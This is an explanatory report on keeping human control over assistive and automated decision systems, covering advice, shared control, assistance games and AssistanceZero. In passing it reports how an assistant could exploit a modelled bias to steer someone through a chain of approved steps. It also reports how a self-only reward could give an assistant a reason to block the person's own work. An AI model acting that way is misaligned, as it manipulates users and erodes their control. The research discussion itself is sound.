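# Preserving human control in assistive and automated decision systems for sequential tasks

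## What separates advice, shared control and automation

Assistive and automated decision systems are machines that help a person make a series of decisions or make those decisions for them. They steer cars and robot arms, propose stock orders and write software. The tasks are sequential because each decision changes the situation for the next one. A person has control over such a system when their own goals direct the task and they can overrule the machine when it goes wrong. Either can hold without the other. Engineers were already working on how to preserve this control in the 1970s, for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The problem has come up again with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer from a short request. In this report, "the assistant" means the machine, whether it advises or acts.

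### One day trip, planned four ways

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) test assistants on simulated people planning a day of sightseeing in a city. The city has 100 sights, each with a location, a visiting time, an admission price and some topics, and each simulated person wants the most enjoyable set of sights that fits into twelve hours.

A person planning a day of sightseeing alone adds and drops sights until the plan looks good. With advice, a program suggests the maritime museum, but the plan changes only if the person adds it. Under shared control, the person might tell the program to move the plan "towards the water", and the program combines that command with its estimate of what the person likes, so it adds the aquarium instead of the pier the person had in mind. Under automation, the program plans the day by itself.

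Decision theory describes all four with the same few parts. The *state* is the current situation, here the set of sights now in the plan (there are 2^100 such sets, about 10^30). An *action* moves the task from one state to another by adding or removing a sight. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *reward function* expresses what the person wants as numbers. De Peuter and Kaski set the reward for each change equal to the improvement it makes, f(new plan) − f(old plan), where f weighs enjoyment against admission prices. The rewards therefore add up to the value of the finished plan minus that of the empty one. Only the person knows f, and they usually cannot write it down.

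The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected total reward from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. (Many models also shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the example below does not.) In an assisted task, it matters a lot whose policy is followed afterwards.

Suppose the day has only two decisions. The morning choice is between an island, worth 2, and the old town, worth 3. On the island, the afternoon choice is between two footpaths, one of which reaches a fort worth 10 before closing time while the other leads to nothing. In the old town, it is between a museum worth 7 and a market worth 5. The assistant has the map and the opening hours and always picks the better option, while the person has neither and picks at random.

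| Morning choice | Assistant chooses the afternoon | Person chooses the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + ½·10 + ½·0 = 7 |
| Old town | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + ½·7 + ½·5 = 9 |

Starting with the island is better than starting with the old town if the assistant stays in control all day, but worse if it hands control to the person at lunch. If the assistant stays on but only advises, the better start depends on *adherence*, the probability p that the person follows a piece of advice. If the person picks at random whenever they don't follow it, the island is worth 7 + 5p and the old town 9 + p, so the island is better only when p is above one half.

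### Six arrangements

A person and a machine can divide the work in many ways. The table below lists some of them, roughly from least to most machine control. The last column is often the quickest way to tell them apart.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person, after a suggestion | The person | Nothing changes |
| Restricted menu | The assistant picks the options, the person picks among them | The person | Nothing changes, but the missing options stay missing |
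| Blended commands | Both, at the same time | The machine carries out the combination | The machine's part may carry on alone, or motion may stop |
| Action after approval | The assistant proposes, the person accepts or refuses | The machine | The proposed action does not happen |
| Action with a right to interrupt | The assistant, unless the person steps in | The machine | The action happens |
| Full automation | The assistant | The machine | The action happens, and the person has no ordinary way to change it |

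Advice differs formally from automation in who chooses the action that changes the state. When an assistant acts directly, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ depends on the assistant's own action a′ and is written T(s′ | s, a′). When the assistant advises, De Peuter and Kaski replace this with a sum over every action a open to the person, Σ π(a | s, a′) · T(s′ | s, a), where π is the person's policy after hearing the advice a′. The assistant can then affect the outcome only through the person's choice. Bad advice does little damage if the person tends to reject it, but that is an assumption, and some biases make people follow bad advice.

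A restricted menu resembles advice in that the person still picks and acts, but the person can't escape the restriction by ignoring it. If a program shows five sights out of 100, the person can't choose any of the other 95, even if they disagree with the selection. The day-trip task includes a mild case of this, because once a plan runs over twelve hours, the only moves left are removals.

The vocabulary for blending goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Human and computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a published debate among human-factors researchers, adds that warnings and decision support do not count as sharing, because the person then decides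 and executes alone. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method of blending, a weighted sum of the two inputs. What happens when the person gives no input depends on the design. In one driving-simulator experiment that de Winter and colleagues discuss, a car whose steering wheel gently pushed towards the lane centre stayed on the road when drivers let go, but it kept its lane less well than when they held the wheel.

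Approval and interruption are easy to confuse because in both the machine acts and the person may refuse, but only approval requires the person to sign off before the action takes effect. People who work with such tools seem to care about this difference. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 written answers onto a five-step scale. In 74% of the answers, the most the developer would accept was AI work that needs sign-off before it takes effect. Another 10% accepted AI that proceeds unless someone vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation. These are stated wishes from one company that favours AI, so they do not show what the developers let their tools do. Developers who found a task more demanding had higher odds of giving up the required sign-off (odds ratio 1.20),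 while demand made no clear difference to whether they let AI produce the work at all (0.97). The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this is only a hint that people treat these as separate concessions.

A single system can also move between these categories. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems; Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) gives the example of a driver-support system that alerts an inattentive driver and moves from advice to automation by braking if the driver does not respond.

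Even the most automated systems may leave the user some control. The highest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is an agent whose user can read its activity logs but cannot give it any input. The user's only control is an emergency switch that shuts off everything, so they can't change a single decision they dislike and keep the rest.

### Effort, autonomy, verification and override

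Comparing these arrangements takes at least four measures, and an arrangement that does well on one can do badly on another.

*Effort* is the actions, answers, control input, time or attention that the task requires from the person. De Peuter and Kaski count each change the person makes to the plan and each question they answer as one interaction. This measure is easy to compute but rather coarse. Comparing two complete day trips and adding a museum each count as one interaction, though most people would find the comparison more tiring.

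*Autonomy* is the person's ability to direct the task by their own goals, which does not require doing every step. Someone who leaves the bus connections to a program and spends the time deciding which museums they care about may direct the day more fully than someone who does it all by hand. Autonomy also differs from the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing and controlling what happens, which can be strong even when the person has little actual control. Writers on AI agents often apply "autonomy" to the machine. Feng and colleagues use it for how far an agent's design lets it run without the user, which is better called the degree of automation.

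*Verification* means that the person checks whether advice or a proposed action is good. How hard this is depends on the question. Checking that a restaurant opens on Mondays takes a minute, but nobody can check by hand that a day trip is the best of 10^30 possible trips, so in practice people verify that a plan is acceptable, not that it is optimal. Approval does not guarantee verification. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem the risk that disengaged users will rubber-stamp an agent's proposals.

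*Override* means that the person rejects, stops, replaces or reverses the machine's choice, and a system may allow some of these but not others. Whether a choice can be reversed depends heavily on the task. In the day-trip problem, the person can always go back to an empty plan. That isn't possible in De Peuter and Kaski's other test problem, managing a stock of products, because a bakery that makes too many croissants in the morning still has them at noon.

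Having a formal right to overrule a system is also different from being able to do so in practice. A person has to notice the problem, know a better action, and have enough time and a working control. Abbink, who argues one side of the debate by de Winter and colleagues, objects that car manufacturers of the time left drivers legally responsible when the automation failed, while the job of supervising it eroded the awareness they needed to step in. Researchers commonly discuss 10 to 30 seconds as the time it takes to get back into the task, so a driver who learns of a failure two seconds before a bend has the right to steer but too little time to use it well. In an experiment Abbink cites, the automation failed silently just before a curve. All the drivers had the right to steer, but those who had been sharing control through the steering wheel recovered and stayed on the road, while those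 who had handed control to the automation took over too late.

De Winter doubts that more human involvement is always worthwhile. Human input can be slow and unreliable, so designers of high-speed trains and nuclear plants shut operators out of the control loop in critical situations. Excluding the operator seems right for tasks where the machine is known to perform better in an emergency, but it is little help where the law still expects the person to catch the machine's failures.

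### Why one scale of automation is not enough

The traditional way to describe these arrangements is a single scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the scale by stage, so that gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting can each have a different level. A program that automatically finds every sight in the city but leaves the choice to the person is then high on gathering information and low on deciding. Driving has its own scale, with levels from 0 to 5, and AI agents have several. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the agent scales by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role.

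Level numbers are not equivalent between scales. At level 4 of the scale that Choudhuri and colleagues use, the AI proceeds unless the developer vetoes it. At level 4 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is an approver, and the agent waits for sign-off on consequential actions. If the person doesn't respond, a consequential action therefore goes ahead on the first scale but not on the second.

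Even if everyone agreed on one scale of automation levels, a single level would not fully describe a system. A driver can use guided steering and adaptive cruise control at the same time, sharing control of the steering with the car while control of the speed passes back and forth between them. No single level describes that car. Systems at the same level can also differ. One that needs approval for each of twenty bookings is at the same level as one that needs a single approval for the whole day, but the user's effort and chance of catching a mistake are quite different. Neighbouring levels, meanwhile, can be more similar than they appear. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a simple approval to do so pose similar risks.

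The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed two axes instead, one for computer automation and one for human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises his idea that more automation need not mean less control, and that designers should often aim for high levels of both. This is an improvement, but a single axis for human control still combines directing the task, checking it and stopping it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores three things separately, each from 0 to 1: how much authority the system has to decide (0.5 if a human approves), how hard it is to override, and how slowly failures come to light. The overall score is the highest of the three, because any one of them can allow unchecked harm. This makes sense for a cautious risk estimate, but a system that scores 0.9 for override difficulty can get the same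 overall score as one that scores 0.9 for slow detection, even though the first needs a better way to stop it and the second needs better monitoring.

Using one scale still makes sense for a survey. A single level per task let Choudhuri and colleagues compare coding with mentoring and security reviews, which justifies the loss of detail. But someone designing a system needs to know which kind of control a higher level would take away.

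### Is shared autonomy a kind of automation?

Roboticists use *shared autonomy* for control that combines the person's commands with the machine's, often with the machine also inferring the person's goal. De Peuter and Kaski class it as automation. In their description, the assistant acts in the environment and need not follow the person's commands. It uses them to infer the reward function, which it then maximises.

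Farhadi and colleagues, who review robot arms, computer cursors and rehabilitation devices, describe it in almost the opposite way. The human leads by setting objectives and making strategic decisions, without having to issue constant low-level commands. They argue that this preserves accountability and the sense of agency. Many of the users they consider control a device through electrical signals from muscles or the brain. These signals are noisy and vary a great deal, even within one person, so a machine that followed them exactly would often do something the person didn't intend.

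Some of the disagreement comes from looking at different machines. De Peuter and Kaski's description fits systems that use the person's command only to estimate the goal, so the machine's own command has all the weight in the weighted sum. It doesn't fit a car with a force-guided steering wheel, because the driver still has a mechanical connection to the front wheels and can change the car's path by pushing against the guidance.

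For those systems, the answer depends on whether we measure override or autonomy. De Peuter and Kaski have the better argument on override, because a person who pulls back on the joystick but can't stop the arm from reaching for the cup has no veto, however good the arm's guesses usually are. The roboticists have a point on autonomy, because a correct guess gets the person the cup they wanted when their own signals might not have. But Farhadi and colleagues themselves note that poor inference puts the machine in conflict with the person's intentions, and the person most needs the veto during those conflicts.

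## How an assistant can advise without knowing the person's goal

An assistant that only advises leaves every decision to the person, but its advice is useful only if it fits what the person wants, which people often can't spell out. An architect, for example, can tell when a floor plan suits a client without having a formula for scoring floor plans. Past plans are a poor guide too, because the next client will want something different. De Peuter and Kaski designed a method for such cases, called AI-advised decision-making. Their assistant starts a task without knowing the person's reward function or the biases that affect their choices, and must infer both during the task.

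### A round of advice

Each round has four steps:

1. The assistant suggests one action, such as adding the maritime museum to the day trip.
2. The person takes that action or a different one.
3. The assistant sees what the person did and what the new state is, and updates its beliefs about the person's goal and biases.
4. It uses the new beliefs to plan its next suggestion.

The assistant starts out knowing the possible states and actions and how each action changes the state. It also has a family of candidate reward functions, which differ in a set of numbers ω, and a model of how people choose, whose biases depend on another set of numbers θ. For the day trip, ω records which of 20 topics the person likes and how much they are willing to spend on admission. θ records how reliably they pick good options and whether they resist large changes to their plan. The assistant also starts with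 a prior probability for each possible ω and θ.

With the person's goal and biases included, the earlier transition formula for advice becomes

T_ω,θ(s′ | s, a′) = Σ π(a | s, a′; θ, ω) · T(s′ | s, a)

As before, the advice a′ affects the outcome only through π, the person's policy after hearing it. If suggesting the museum raises the chance that the person adds it from 20% to 70%, that increase is the suggestion's only effect on the plan. But the assistant doesn't know ω and θ, so it doesn't know which version of the formula applies to the person.

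### How the modelled person responds

To fill in π, De Peuter and Kaski assume that a person makes two choices. Before considering the advice, the person thinks of an action of their own. The chance that they settle on action a is proportional to

p₀(a) · exp(β₁ · Q(a))

where p₀(a) is how readily the action comes to mind and Q(a) is the action value as the person estimates it. That estimate can be wrong, because the person may look only a few steps ahead or misjudge distances. The number β₁ measures sensitivity to value. At zero the person ignores value altogether, and as β₁ grows they pick the option they rate highest more and more reliably.

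The person then compares their own idea a with the advice a′, and switches with probability

P(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)]))

With a sensitivity β₂ of 1, a person accepts advice that is better than their own idea by 2 about 88% of the time, and advice that is worse by 2 about 12% of the time. With a sensitivity of 3, those figures become 99.8% and 0.2%. If the advice and the person's idea are equally good, the person switches half the time, whatever the sensitivity. In design tasks, the model adds a comparison in which the person considers leaving the plan as it is.

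Two features of this model matter for the results. It has no term for trust or distrust of machines, so the modelled person judges advice only by how good it looks. In the day-trip simulation, β₂ is also ten times β₁, on the grounds that comparing two options is easier than finding a good one. With that ratio, a person who would pick the better of two similar options only 55% of the time without advice would accept it as advice 88% of the time.

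### What an acceptance or a refusal reveals

Suppose the assistant gives even odds to two possible goals, seeing ships and seeing paintings. It suggests a maritime museum, which beats the person's own idea by 2 if they like ships and falls short of it by 2 if they like paintings. The person accepts. With a sensitivity of 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(ships | accepted) = (0.5 · 0.88) / (0.5 · 0.88 + 0.5 · 0.12) = 0.88

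A second acceptance of the same sort would raise this to 98%. A refusal at the start would have lowered it to 12%.

Refusals are harder to interpret when the person may be biased. Designers often cling to the design they already have, and De Peuter and Kaski build this *anchoring bias* into about half of their simulated day-trippers, who refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a person turns down a museum two kilometres from the route, and the assistant had also given even odds to this bias, the refusal may reflect the distance rather than a dislike of museums.

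| Possible person | Chance of refusing | Belief before | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes ships, no bias | 12% | 25% | 4% |
| Likes ships, anchored | 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Likes paintings, no bias | 88% | 25% | 29% |
| Likes paintings, anchored | 100% | 25% | 33% |

The assistant's belief that the person likes ships falls from 50% to 37%, not to 12%, because the distance explains part of the refusal. If the assistant then suggests an old sailing ship 200 metres from the route and the person accepts, its belief that the person likes ships rises to 81%, and its belief that the person has the anchoring bias rises to 83%. An assistant that assumed nobody has the bias would have concluded too much from the refusal and might have stopped suggesting ships. One that assumed everybody has it would have learned nothing from the refusal and would never suggest a distant sight, even to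 someone glad to walk there.

### Planning the next suggestion

A suggestion can be worth making because the response reveals the person's goal, even if another suggestion has a higher immediate expected value. Suppose an assistant can make one suggestion in the morning and one in the afternoon to a person who is equally likely to love ships or paintings and who accepts only advice that suits them. In the morning it can suggest a park, worth 1 to anyone, or the maritime museum, worth 1.5 to a ship lover and 0 to a painting lover. In the afternoon it can suggest a harbour cruise, worth 4 to a ship lover and 0 to a painting lover, or a gallery tour, worth 0 to a ship lover and 4 to a painting lover. The park has the higher expected value in the morning (1 against 0.75), but everyone accepts it, so the assistant has to guess in the afternoon, for an expected total of 1 + 2 = 3. Only a ship lover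 accepts the museum, so after suggesting it the assistant knows which afternoon activity to suggest, and the expected total is 0.75 + 4 = 4.75.

Nobody can do this sum exactly when there are 100 sights and thousands of possible people. De Peuter and Kaski estimate it with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before each simulation, the planner draws one possible person, a goal with a set of biases, from its current beliefs. It then simulates how that person would respond to a series of suggestions and scores the outcome by that person's own reward function. At each point it tries the suggestion with the highest value of

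Q(h, a′) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a′))

Here h is the history so far, Q is the average score after suggestion a′ in earlier simulations, and N counts visits. The square-root term favours suggestions that the planner has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly it favours them. At the end, the planner recommends the suggestion with the highest average.

This procedure takes account of future learning without calculating each future belief separately. Simulated ship lovers mostly accept the museum, so most of the simulated people in the "accepted" branch are ship lovers, and the cruise scores well there. But even looking only two steps ahead, the planner ran 750,000 simulations for every suggestion, and a single simulated day trip took about ten hours of processor time.

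### Results for day trips

De Peuter and Kaski ran the day-trip simulation 75 times, each time with a new simulated person and new sights. They compared advice against no assistance and against three kinds of automation. One program watched the person plan alone for a while, inferred their goal, and planned the trip itself from the beginning. Another repeatedly asked the person which of two trips they preferred, and then planned the trip. The third changed the plan by default but could hand a step back to the person when its uncertainty was too high.

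From 18 interactions onward, people with advice had significantly better trips than people with any of these alternatives. De Peuter and Kaski also tested a hybrid that could either advise or change the plan directly, and it beat all the alternatives from 8 interactions onward. Advice is slow at first because the trip starts empty and the person must act at least once to add each sight, while a program that changes the plan itself can fill the whole day without asking. Counting only the person's interactions therefore favours automation early on.

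The hybrid could also avoid the anchoring bias by adding a distant sight that the person refused to consider, which seems to explain much of its lead over plain advice. In 50 further runs with unbiased people, plain advice beat the alternatives from 9 interactions onward instead of 18, and being able to change the plan directly brought no significant benefit. The hybrid's gain comes with less control for the simulated person, who can't interrupt it when it makes a bad change.

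Versions of the assistant that assumed everyone was anchored, or that no one was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions than the version that inferred the bias. Before that, the versions differed little, because nearby sights are attractive to begin with whether or not the person is biased.

### Results for managing stock

In the inventory task, the simulated person decides how much of three products to make in each of 50 time steps. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out loses future business. The person knows how much profit each product brings and how large these two costs are, but the assistant doesn't. The person also misjudges demand. True demand varies around an average, but the person plans for a single figure, the average plus θ standard deviations. A person with a positive θ is optimistic and produces too much, while one with a negative θ is pessimistic and runs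 out. For each method, the table shows the mean reward over 20 runs and how much of the gap between no help and automation with a known goal the method closed.

| Method | Mean reward (± standard error) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 ± 11.7 | 0% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 ± 8.7 | 62% |
| Learn by watching, then automate (best result) | 165.6 ± 9.0 | 66% |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 | 80% |
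| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 | 97% |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 ± 7.6 | 100% |

Advice did nearly as well as a program that knew the goal from the start. About half of the advice's lead over the best learn-then-automate result depended on inferring the person's bias. The reward fell to 175.5 when the assistant assumed that people judge demand correctly. It was 179.9 when the assistant assumed everyone was an optimist and 173.3 when it assumed everyone was a pessimist.

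The ranking changes if the person's effort counts. Advice earned 185.5, but the person had to make all 50 production decisions. When very little effort was allowed, the best policy was to automate from the prior beliefs without consulting the person. The partial-automation program never handed back control in this task, so it earned 163.1 without any effort from the person. The hybrid did best from 19 interactions until the very end, when plain advice overtook it. A baker who wants the highest profit should take the advice, but one who would rather spend the time on something else could reasonably choose partial automation and accept the lower profit.

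### Does advice win because people ignore bad advice?

De Peuter and Kaski found that differences in how accurately the assistants learned the goal were too small to explain the advising assistant's lead. They think it matters more that the person usually ignores bad advice, while a bad action changes the plan. All the methods made mistakes late in the task. For the day trip, the assistant tracked 1,024 candidate people, but 20 topics that a person may or may not like already give over a million combinations. Often none of the candidates matched the real goal, and the assistant became confident in a wrong one. An automating program then builds its error into the plan before the person can reject it.

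The inventory results support this explanation. The hybrid could do everything the adviser could, so with perfect planning and accurate beliefs it would never have done worse, but it scored ten points lower. Either some of its direct actions were based on mistaken beliefs, or having more options made its search less thorough. In both cases, the person had no chance to catch the error.

But the simulation can't show that people catch bad advice, because the simulated people were built with that ability. They followed the same kind of choice model that the assistant used to predict their choices. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the assistant has the wrong model of how people choose.

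A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes clear how much depends on this ability. It covers single decisions with a right answer. Let P be the person's accuracy alone and M the machine's. Let c be how often a person who is wrong follows correct advice, and w how often a person who is right follows wrong advice. The accuracy with advice is

P · M + P · (1 − M) · (1 − w) + (1 − P) · M · c

If the person follows correct and wrong advice equally often (c = w), this simplifies to P + c · (M − P). The result lies between the person's accuracy and the machine's, so together they can't be more accurate than the better of the two. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time and a machine that is right 75% of the time reach 85% together if the person accepts good and bad advice at the rates in the earlier example, 88% and 12%. If the person accepts both half the time, they reach 67.5%, which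 is worse than letting the machine decide.

Real people can be much closer to the second case. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With plain advice, participants followed correct advice 68% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time. They followed both kinds more often (77% and 65%) when they also saw explanations and the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Their final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, so the AI alone would have done better in every condition.

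This doesn't refute the day-trip result. Car prices are a matter of fact, and the AI had better information about them than most participants. People planning a day out know best whether they like maritime museums, so they should find it easier to spot bad advice about their own tastes. The inventory task is more like pricing cars, though, because a person who overestimates the demand for croissants will think advice to bake too many is reasonable. The car study also involved separate judgements. In a sequential task, a person might notice a mistake later from its consequences, or the mistake might already have ruled out the better options.

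### Biases and goals can look the same

To infer what a person wants, the assistant also has to tell their biases from their preferences, which it can't do from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who fills a day trip with maritime sights may love ships and plan well, may have no preferences and just act this way, or may hate ships and always plan the trip they would like least.

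More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation also fails, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Describing a planner that always produces the observed behaviour takes little more than describing the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the description, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account of human bias is much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates what those people wanted from how they erred has to include the strength of the effect in each case.

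The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these, but people routinely assume them when they judge each other. De Peuter and Kaski build them into their model by deciding in advance that a day-tripper wants interesting topics at a reasonable price, that sensitivity to value is positive, and that refusing distant sights is a bias. Given these assumptions, the assistant identified the bias parameters with 95% accuracy after two interactions, but the simulated people it was tested on were based on the same assumptions.

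A real person with a sore knee might turn down every sight more than 500 metres away. Their behaviour would look identical to the anchoring bias, but it is a preference. The reward functions in the simulation have no term for walking, so the assistant would have to treat the refusals as a bias. An adviser that makes this mistake does little harm, since the person can keep refusing. The hybrid would add the distant sight itself, which is the feature that helped it most in the simulation, and would override what this person wants.

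A practical approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions work that does this, including a study that estimated drivers' skill using the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. The same paper warns that inferring goals can be very brittle when the model of behaviour is wrong. People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning how a person falls short of optimal behaviour assume that the person's policy stays fixed. De Peuter and Kaski assume this too, although their method is for problems the person has never faced before, where they would probably learn a lot along the way.

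De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could use a model of someone's biases, even an accurate one, to weaken that person's control. Working around a bias and exploiting it take the same skill. If a person won't consider sights more than 500 metres away, an assistant can suggest a minor sight 400 metres away, which extends the route, and then a major one 400 metres further on. This is helpful if the person would love the major sight, but manipulative if the sight's owner pays for visitors. The person approves every step in both cases, so the right to refuse offers little protection.

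Steering people may not even require a detailed model of them. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an algorithm that relied on one general tendency, people's attraction to regularity, and outperformed every other entry in a competition to influence people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that manipulation could be defined as pushing a person into situations where they choose badly by their own standards. Checking for that requires knowing the person's standards, which again raises the problem of telling biases from goals.

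### Assistance games

The assistant is uncertain about the person's goal in both AI-advised decision-making and an *assistance game*, but it can act only in the latter. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as a two-player game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. In each step both choose an action, and the next state s′ follows from the current state s and both actions with probability T(s′ | s, a_person, a_assistant). The assistant tries to maximise the expected total of the shared reward. The person's actions advance the task and also give the assistant evidence about the goal.

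The assistant's score depends on the person's real goal, not their approval, so it gains nothing by merely looking helpful. It also has a reason to find out what the person wants before doing anything drastic. (The off-switch game, discussed later, applies the same reasoning to being switched off.) These incentives hold in the ideal game, but a real assistant has only its own estimate of the goal, and its actions take effect even when that estimate is wrong.

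An assistant that can act has to decide when to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a comparison of expected values. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a request means, the right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question reduces the value by 2. Acting without asking is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 8, so the assistant should ask. If the person can correct a wrong action afterwards, and doing so reduces the value by 3, acting is worth 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 7 = 9.1, so the assistant should act without asking. How often an assistant should ask therefore depends partly on whether its actions can be reversed.

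Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a language-model assistant on this principle. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent in plain words. On household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The users were again simulated, but this test was harder than De Peuter and Kaski's because the simulator differed from the assistant's internal model of the user.

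### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game is difficult because the assistant has to plan over everything the person might want and everything it might learn. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note that this strategy is in general too hard to compute during the task, but they identify a class of games that can be solved exactly. In these games, the person picks an action to signal the goal and the robot interprets it as a signal, which removes the uncertainty in a single step. For example, a person stacking blocks might have two equally good first moves and choose the one that makes no sense for any other structure. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the idea on a simple block-building task.

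Laidlaw and colleagues applied an approximate method to a much larger problem. In their version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house whose design it can't see in advance. There are over 10^400 possible houses. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1 point, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous. Unlike the shared reward, it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

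The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the person's goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose actions. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house. The builder's actions fell from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%.

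They also compared eight models of the human builder against recordings of five real people. Models that assumed people act optimally, or optimally with some noise, predicted them poorly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning matched people best overall and produced the most helpful assistants. De Peuter and Kaski simulated people with a noisily optimal model that added specific biases and limited foresight, so the Minecraft result is a reason to doubt that their assistant would predict real people as well as it predicted simulated ones.

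Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, in varying order, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The participants didn't know which assistant they had.

| Helper | Mean helpfulness, out of 5 (90% interval) |
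|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest.

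So an assistant can help real people by acting while uncertain of their goal, which De Peuter and Kaski's simulations could not establish for advice. But the conditions were favourable. Each participant saw the finished house as a transparent overlay, so they could spot a wrong block at once and remove it in one action. An architect has no such overlay, and a baker can't undo a batch that is already baked. The study measured effort and perceived helpfulness but not whether people felt the house was still theirs. The shared reward doesn't account for this either, since a block counts the same whoever places it, even if it belongs to the part of the house the person was looking forward to building.

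## Why the best action can be bad advice

A person who can refuse advice may follow one suggestion and ignore the next. This can do harm in a sequential task, where the best first step is often best only if the right second step follows it. Even an assistant with a perfect model of what the person wants, recommending the best action every time, can therefore leave them worse off than they would have been without it.

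### Advice that people follow some of the time

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows why the best action can be bad advice, using a task with two choices. Going left at the first choice earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right earns nothing but leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total of 1. An inexperienced person goes left at the first choice, and would pick at random if they reached the second.

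Suppose an assistant recommends going right both times. The person follows each recommendation with probability p, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The value of this advice is easiest to find by starting from the end:

1. At the second choice, the person goes right with probability p + (1 − p)/2 and left with probability (1 − p)/2. Right earns 1 and left loses 1, so the expected reward is the difference between these probabilities, which is p.
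2. At the first choice, the person refuses with probability 1 − p and earns 0.5. With probability p they go right and reach the second choice, which is worth p.

The total is therefore

(1 − p) · 0.5 + p · p = (1 − p)/2 + p²

| Adherence p | Recommend right both times | Best possible advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

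Recommending "right" helps only if p is above one half. It does the most harm at p = 0.25, where one time in four the person gives up a guaranteed 0.5 for a second choice worth only 0.25 to them. The day trip with the island and the old town had the same structure, except that here the person can also refuse the first suggestion.

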